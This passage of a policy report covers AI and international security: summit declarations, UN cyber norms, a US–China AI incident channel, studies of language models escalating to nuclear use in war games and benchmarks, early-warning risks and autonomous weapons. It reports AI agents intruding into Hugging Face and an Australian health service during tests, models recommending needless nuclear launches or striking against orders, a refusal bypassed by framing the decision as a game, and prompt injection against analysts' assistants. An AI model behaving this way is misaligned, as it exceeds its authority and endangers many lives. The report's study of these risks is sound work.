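India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The declaration opens with a principle translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists pillars that include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and job skills. Of the declaration's seven pillars, "secure and trusted" AI is the closest to cyberattacks, and none is devoted to catastrophic harm or misuse.

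The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary. Signatory counts differ, perhaps because some signatories joined late or some outlets included international organisations. Bhavsar gives 88 countries, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 countries and organisations.

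Coverage of catastrophic misuse in the summit texts shrank between 2023 and 2026, while the evidence for it grew. This probably happened for two reasons. Hosts choose the agenda, and India wanted to talk about development. A text that more than 80 governments can accept also has to leave out whatever divides them.

The wording of these declarations does not reliably show how worried governments are. California and the EU wrote cyber risks from frontier models into their rules during the same years, and in November 2026 the Swiss, Italian and Canadian cybersecurity agencies issued far blunter warnings than any summit had. A cybersecurity agency can publish a warning without the agreement of dozens of other governments that a summit text needs.

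### The UN's norms for states in cyberspace

The UN's texts are older and deal directly with what states do to each other's computers. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report on 23 December 2015, the same day that Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's electricity grid.

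The norms don't mention AI, but they apply to whatever tool a state uses. An intelligence service that used an AI agent to shut down a foreign hospital would break them just as if it had used human hackers.

The norms are harder to apply when no state ordered the attack, because several of them depend on what a state intends or knows. Nobody intended the Hugging Face break-in, so if similar AI agents damaged a foreign power grid, the norm on infrastructure would not clearly cover it. To deal with criminals, a separate norm asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. UN experts explained in 2021 that a government that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps to end it, but need not monitor every computer in the country. This approach works when a foreign ministry has days to pass on a warning, but attackers using ARTEX have needed only hours.

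Under another norm, states should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. It is debatable whether ARTEX, which its developer released for authorised security testing, is such a tool, and the same could be said of almost any open-weight model that can write exploits. The norm on responsible reporting of vulnerabilities fits the new situation better. Under that norm, states should encourage people who find flaws to report them, and should share information about remedies. This matters more when one model can find thousands of flaws.

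In July 2025, states agreed to set up a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, to continue these discussions, and it began work in 2026. Earlier UN groups had temporary mandates, so governments had to negotiate whether and how to continue each time one ran out. Any member state can now raise AI-run attacks at regular meetings. But the Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so a government that has carried out an attack can block criticism of it. The body also has no power to investigate.

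### The US–China alert channel

A smaller arrangement, in which the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents, might do more than a broad international declaration. The two countries have most of the leading AI developers, and each suspects the other of hacking it. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, the Chinese government might well mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick and believable warning could prevent retaliation.

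On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

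After President Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The two match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

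Progress since then has been slow. On 11 November the Treasury released remarks in which Bessent gave no start date for the alert channel and did not explain how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that six days later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent lists an understanding about military AI decisions among the trip's main achievements, but the article does not mention the alert channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami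 in mid-December.

Experts disagree about what is holding back US-China dialogue on AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that some see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, with mistrust as the main obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle, because in both countries several agencies share responsibility for frontier AI without a settled system for coordinating them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, with delegations that include both senior officials and experts. They think a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled partly because the delegations lacked that mix.

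The lack of a definition of "incident" seems the most serious of these problems. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. A low threshold would also cause problems, because many ARTEX users run Chinese models, and the officials on duty would soon stop reading alerts if every intrusion involving such a model required one.

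Officials could also use the channel only after an incident had been reported to them. Until OpenAI's investigators connected the Hugging Face break-in to their own test, no American official could have explained it. Even the 72 hours that New York will give developers to report an incident could be too long in a crisis. A government that ordered an attack would be unlikely to disclose it through the channel, so the channel would not have helped against the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China. Nor would it inform countries outside the arrangement, such as Australia. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise.

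These limits leave one important use, explaining an accident before the other side responds to it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before they face an emergency. Officials who have already exchanged many routine notices are more likely to believe an alarming one.

| Instrument | Date | Harm named | Signatories | Binding force |
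|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norms | 2015 | Intentional damage to critical infrastructure, among others | 20 countries' experts; General Assembly called on all members to follow them | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic" harm, deliberate or not; cybersecurity and biotechnology | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | "Severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU, without China | None |
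| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Severe risks, with thresholds set by each company | 16 companies; others later | Voluntary |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information | 61, without the US and Britain | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | No pillar on catastrophic harm | 88 to 91, by different counts | Voluntary |
| US–China alert channel | Agreed September 2026 | "Incidents", not publicly defined | US and China | Political agreement; no start date by mid-November |

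### Whether the declarations changed anything

The AI summits do not appear to have restrained hacking. Attacks by AI agents have multiplied since Bletchley, and no government is known to have given up a hacking operation because of a summit. But the summits also led to institutions and publications, some of which have mattered.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists its planned functions as testing advanced systems, doing safety research and sharing information. The institute has since tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills on simulated networks, so the public does not have to rely mainly on Anthropic, which sells AI, for information about them. The declaration deserves only part of the credit, because Britain had set up a task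 force for this work months before the summit.

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report and backed a panel of experts from many countries. The report does not oblige anyone to act, but it gives a small country's finance ministry the same summary of the evidence that a large intelligence service could write for itself.

The promises that companies made in Seoul are the easiest to test, because they had a deadline, the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they would very likely have them even without the promises. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened, which suggests that the deadline worked. But the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks suggest that their quality is poor.

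Those frameworks then made it easier to legislate, because lawmakers could require what the largest companies were already doing. The requirements for large developers in California's SB 53 are close to what the companies had already promised in Seoul, and New York followed with a similar law. It is hard to know whether California would have acted without Seoul. Ministers also promised shared thresholds, but the nearest thing to one is the casualty figure that New York copied from California.

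## How AI could contribute to nuclear war

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and nine states together hold roughly 12,000 warheads. AI could make such a war more likely in three ways. Models that advise leaders could recommend escalation. AI could leave less time to detect and assess a possible attack, or introduce false information into that process. AI that helps find submarines and missile launchers could make a government fear losing its nuclear forces, so that striking first seems safer than waiting.

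### Why a human decision does not remove the danger

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does much less to prevent harm from an AI's bad advice or false warnings, because these could mislead a leader before they decide.

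Imagine that a model mistranslates an intercepted message during a crisis, so that a routine exercise looks like preparation for an attack. A second model includes the mistranslation in a summary for warning officers. Staff then ask the model for options, and it drafts four, three of which involve force. The president chooses one of the four, so a human makes the decision, but the models have already influenced what the president believes and which options the president considers.

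A human check reduces the danger only by the share of errors it catches. Advisers who catch nine in ten false assessments cut the danger by 90%, but if they are rushed and catch only one in ten, they cut it by 10%, even though a human is formally in control in both cases.

People often trust automated systems too much. In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after their software misidentified the aircraft as missiles. The crews had been trained to trust the software and had little time to question it. But people also misread accurate information from these systems. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Better software might have prevented that mistake, so keeping AI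 out of crises would have drawbacks too.

Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, reports experts' fear that leaders will come to rely on AI so heavily that they launch nuclear weapons if it tells them to. This has not been established. A good test would put experienced officials in a simulated crisis, give some of them a model that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recalls that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game with human players that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. It calls for similar games about AI that supports military decisions. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers recruited players with at least ten years of national security experience to study how AI might affect a crisis between nuclear powers.

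AI is already used in work that surrounds nuclear decisions. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech by the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret vast streams of data. Kimball worries that the speed AI adds will weaken human oversight of both war plans and the final decision.

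Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts find it increasingly hard to separate nuclear decisions from conventional ones. For example, a model might recommend a conventional strike on a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles. The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not apply to that strike, but the other side might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

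### Kenneth Payne's simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game and found that the models could be more aggressive.

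*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave over a long crisis. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

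On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action. The two did not have to match, so the model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each action but not its rank in that range.

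Payne also included accidents. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than intended, and only the side responsible learned that this was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games.

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use (limited strikes on military targets), and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threatening cities. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every action ranked at or above a limited strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats. The overcount is probably small, since he mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

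| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the tactical level | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

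Models reached all-out war three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets" just before the deadline. An accident turned the order into an attack on the capital and population centres.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. But the deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios in which Payne set deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the models read that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" because defeat would destroy their country's independence.

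Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model picked any of them in more than 650 choices. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of cases. Threats seldom made the opponent back down. It de-escalated 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level, and 18% of the time after one at or above tactical nuclear use.

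The game's rules help explain this. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, a large enough lead won the game, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. Using a nuclear weapon to gain territory therefore only moved a model closer to winning, whereas a real president would have to live with the consequences.

Escalation depended on the choice of model as well as the rules of the game. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

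### The nuclear decision benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested advice more directly by asking models to recommend a course of action. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. The researchers varied the country making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. Scale AI announced the results on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

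In the escalation scenarios, each model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23% from GLM, the highest. Both models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

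The models' answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. A more consistent model is not necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

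Recommendations also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in states' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. A quarter of the reviewed responses that advised China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

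The benchmark's nuclear use rate is below 2% and Payne's is 95%, partly because the first is per decision and the second is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, which is Gemini's rate in the benchmark, at least one side would use a nuclear weapon in about 45% of games. A small chance per decision can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. The remaining gap between 45% and 95% probably comes from Payne's scenarios, his rules and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

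### How far the tests apply to real advice

A model that plays a president in a game may act differently from one that advises an official. Several models refuse when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) therefore presented the decision as a move in a board game and cast nine models as advisers. Only the advised country had nuclear weapons, and its rival could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians, and it said that the leadership expected to win.

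In one version, the country was already winning, so a nuclear launch was unnecessary. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still recommended one in all 30 English runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The refusals to direct questions are somewhat reassuring, but Touchent bypassed them just by calling the decision a game, and a military planner might do the same unintentionally.

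Touchent also found that Claude Sonnet's launch rate in that version fell from 40% in English to zero in Japanese. In a follow-up, the model was prompted in English and told which language to reason in. It launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Its answers often mentioned moral costs and lost lives when it reasoned in Japanese. The language effect did not appear in models that recommended launching almost every time.

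GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark and always recommended it in Touchent's English version. In Payne's games, its behavior ranged from restraint to nuclear strikes, depending on the scenario. No single launch rate describes this model, and the same is probably true of other models.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the game's objectives cause much of the escalation. They let AI players set their own goals and write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The players found ways out of two crises, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When they gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect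 of the goal from the effect of free-form moves. Their result is still troubling because real governments usually have goals in a border dispute.

Multiple-choice questions may also force a model to give advice it would not otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. Their alternatives mostly combined the original options or attached conditions to them, and only one of the 40 alternatives across all four subjects included a nuclear element. So the models probably would not have given very different advice without the fixed list. Payne's list was even less restrictive, since it included many peaceful moves that the models did not choose.

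Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause of models' escalation in their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make deterrence credible, while officials' doubts stay in classified files. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about the models and show very little about how human leaders would behave. That is right, but it limits conclusions about war more than conclusions about the advice models would give, which depend on the models' own behaviour.

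RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which AI models sometimes used nuclear weapons, but their use was usually limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

War games run by AI models could also mislead armed forces. A model playing one side may choose an aggressive move, and a model acting as referee may then rule that the move succeeded. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation through the referee's rulings among five ways such games can fail, and argues that nobody should use AI war games for planning or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe.

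All the models in these studies are outdated, and Payne expected his results to go out of date quickly. Newer models could be more careful, but being more capable may not be enough to make them so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites tests of 12 models from 2025, in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders. In Touchent's test, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a needless launch less often than the more capable Sonnet 4.6.

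*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) informally tested models from late 2026. The models had to decide whether to launch a conventional strike on an enemy missile battery in a crowded district, killing 1,000 civilians to save 1,000 of their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the strike would kill Americans, but did so in 27 of 32 when it would kill Chinese or Iranian civilians. Playing the United States against China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs; playing China against the United States, it never did. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The samples are small and the test did not directly measure nuclear use, but it suggests that a new model can still give very different advice when only the names of the countries change.

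This evidence shows that a model's restraint can disappear with a deadline, a stated goal or a change of language, but not how likely AI advice is to cause a war. An official in a real crisis would not know which wording had produced the advice. Replacing one model with another may have a similar effect. When the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models after a contract dispute, it may have changed how forceful the system's suggestions were.

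### False warnings and lost time

AI could make nuclear decisions safer by analysing warnings faster, which would give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile will land 25 minutes after sensors detect it. Officers need ten minutes to assess the warning, and sending and carrying out an order takes another ten, which leaves the president five minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to four minutes, the president has eleven. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes this benefit but also warns that an AI system could report an attack that is not happening.

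In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as launches.

A modern AI model might recognise the sunlight that a Soviet early-warning system mistook for missile launches in 1983, but it might still fail on the next unusual pattern. There is no data from a real large-scale nuclear attack, so engineers have to train models on missile tests and simulations, which may leave out whatever causes the next false alarm.

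A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose it detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm every ten years, while the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real, and officers are right to doubt it. But if leaders think there is a 5% chance of attack in one especially tense week, they would calculate that an alarm that week is about 96% likely to be real. False alarms are therefore most convincing during a crisis, when they are also most dangerous. AI that leads leaders to overestimate the chance of an attack can make a false alarm more convincing, even if the missile sensors work as designed.

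Faster planning gives the president no extra time if generals use it to demand an earlier answer, before incoming missiles can hit the silos. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned in November that AI could shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to defuse a crisis. He also granted that it could identify threats more accurately. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could give leaders too much information to absorb. A president with eleven minutes to read 60 pages of analysis may understand less than one with five minutes to read a single page.

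An enemy, or a third party that wants two other states to fight, could deliberately corrupt the assessment. It might fake a video of a general ordering mobilisation, or use prompt injection against the analysts' AI assistant. Fausto worries that such disinformation could feed directly into military responses. Software that merges many sources makes the disinformation harder to notice, because one false report can appear in three summaries and look like three separate confirmations.

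AI could also weaken the check that satellites and ground radars provide on each other. If one AI system interprets data from both, a fault could produce the same error in both assessments. Armed forces could reduce this risk by keeping the two assessments separate and letting officers see the original signals. But this requires more people and time, and the main reason for buying the AI is to save both.

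### Submarines, mobile launchers and command systems

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. If a state can still destroy its attacker's cities after a surprise attack, it has little reason to fire first, and its rivals have little reason to attack it. Several nuclear powers protect this ability by hiding missiles on submarines or on trucks that move around the country. If AI made these forces easy to find, an attacker might hope to destroy them all, and their owner might decide to launch them before they could be destroyed.

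To track submarines, AI could search recordings from underwater microphones, data from undersea drones and satellite images of the surface for patterns that people miss. The attacker has to find every submarine, so its chance of complete success is much lower than its chance of finding any one. For four submarines that it finds independently, the chances are:

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all four | Chance that at least one stays hidden |
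|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Even with a 0.9 chance of finding each of the four submarines, the attacker would face a one in three chance of missing at least one, which might carry dozens of warheads. Few leaders would accept those odds, especially since the attacker would also have to keep track of all four and sink them at nearly the same time.

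Assuming that each submarine's discovery is independent is optimistic, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has secretly developed a method that reveals every submarine, and that without it the rival finds none. Each submarine still has a 0.1 chance of discovery, but the chance of finding all four is now also 0.1, a thousand times higher than in the first row of the table. Small fleets are also more exposed. Britain and France each have four missile submarines, and sometimes only one is at sea. The others may be in port, where they are easy to find.

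Submarines are very hard to detect. Seawater blocks radar almost completely and light within a few hundred metres, and the quietest submarines make little more noise than the sea around them. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise but cannot recover one that no sensor recorded. An attacker would need a huge number of sensors in the right places, and the other side could jam them, send out decoys or use its own AI to learn which sounds reveal its submarines.

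Mobile launchers are easier to see, since AI can sort satellite images far faster than analysts can. But half an hour after a satellite spots a truck that drives at 40 km/h, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. An attacker whose missile takes half an hour to arrive therefore needs almost continuous tracking. Radar satellites can see through clouds that block ordinary cameras, but crews can hide launchers in tunnels and deploy decoys. If an AI system recognised 90% of 50 real launchers, the five it missed could still destroy five cities. A country with few launchers and few suitable roads, such as North Korea, is more vulnerable.

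AI could also help intruders get into the systems that detect attacks and carry orders. AI agents have already broken into the networks of infrastructure operators, but nuclear command systems are better isolated and have backups such as airborne command posts. Cutting communications would not reliably prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed.

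A less ambitious intrusion may be more dangerous. An intelligence service might enter another country's command network only to spy, but the country that discovers the intrusion cannot rule out that the intruder also left a way to block its launch orders. During a crisis, that country might give its commanders authority to launch on their own or put its missiles on higher alert.

These reactions depend on what a government believes, so AI could cause harm even without making submarines visible. A state that wrongly thinks its rival has found its submarines may prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Governments can hardly reassure each other, because proving that they cannot find a rival's submarines would require revealing how they search for them. Physical obstacles make a successful disarming strike on a large submarine fleet very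 unlikely for now, but they do less to reduce the fear of one, especially while AI is improving so quickly.

### Deterrence by sabotage of AI projects

One proposed answer is for states to threaten each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argued that a state with far superior AI might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded. They would spy on it, secretly sabotage its training runs, attack its data centres or power supply with malware, and in the last resort bomb the buildings. If every state knew this, none would have much reason to race for dominance.

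Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this threat of sabotage "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the threat already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want states to agree which projects would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

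Sabotaging a rival's AI project has some precedent in Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Stuxnet delayed its enrichment without ending it. Sabotaging an AI project might achieve even less, because a developer can copy a model's weights to another site and continue there. Nuclear retaliation deters because nobody could recover from it quickly, whereas a company might replace a damaged data centre within a year or two.

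The trigger is also hard to define. A training run that would produce a dangerous model looks much like one that would produce a better office assistant, whereas satellites can detect a missile launch. A government that fears it will notice a dangerous run too late has a reason to attack early, which recreates the first-strike problem the proposal is supposed to solve.

Sabotage of AI development could start a nuclear crisis. Military and civilian users increasingly depend on the same companies' models, so malware aimed at a training run might also disable software that an army uses to interpret warnings. A missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. If each side expected sabotage, even an accident could be mistaken for it, because engineers may need days to learn why a data centre failed. The two governments could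 use the planned US–China alert channel to explain such failures quickly.

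## Autonomous weapons, mass killing and seizure of power

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but almost any army can buy armed drones, and the cheapest cost a few hundred dollars each. Some researchers fear that drones which choose their own targets could one day kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction. Others worry that a leader could seize power with forces that never refuse an order. Both fears depend on machines replacing the people who now have to agree to each attack.

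### Which weapons are autonomous

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects and engages its own targets once activated. A person steers a remotely piloted drone by video and decides what it hits. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that one operator can direct many of them. Only some swarms choose their own targets. AI-assisted targeting helps people choose what or whom to attack, and any kind of weapon can carry out the strike.

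Real weapons can be hard to classify under these definitions. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Many small Ukrainian drones, for example, now have software for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle and the drone follows it, even if jamming cuts the video link. The drone is not autonomous under the directive because the pilot chose the target, but nobody can call it back once the link is lost. If a programmer let the same software switch to a better target on the way, the drone would count as autonomous, and an inspector could not see the difference from the outside.

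The definition also covers some weapons that use hardly any AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar that is transmitting. Swarms are harder to classify. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated which of them would strike and when.

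| System | Who or what picks the target | Autonomous under the directive | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Ukrainian short-range drone | Pilot | No | Little or none |
| The same drone with automatic final approach | Pilot marks it, software follows it | No | Narrow |
| Basic version of Russia's Geran long-range drone | Planner enters coordinates before launch | No | Little or none |
| Harpy | The weapon, from radar signals | Yes | Little or none |
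| Swarmer's software | People choose it, drones divide the work | Borderline | Narrow |
| Lavender, Israel's program for rating people in Gaza | Software proposes, officer approves | No | Narrow |
| Maven, the US system | Software proposes, officer approves | No | Narrow image recognition and a frontier model |

A frontier model is too large to run on the computer inside a cheap drone, so militaries are more likely to use it for planning and command. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. A language model is well suited to that job, but an error in translating one order could misdirect fifty drones.

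The directive permits autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most of them and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that followed two months later. The command's name shows how much the Pentagon expects to depend on autonomous machines, though the name alone doesn't mean that the command's weapons will choose their own targets.

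### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because one person could launch a great many of them. The argument has four premises: killing would scale with the number of machines rather than soldiers, software could select the targets, the weapons would keep getting cheaper, and small groups would get access to them.

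Labour limits how many drone attacks an army can launch today. If a crew can fly ten attacks a day, an army would need 1,000 trained crews to launch 10,000 in a day. Autonomous drones would need no pilots, but people would still have to transport, charge, arm and launch them. An army could spend money to automate some of that work too.

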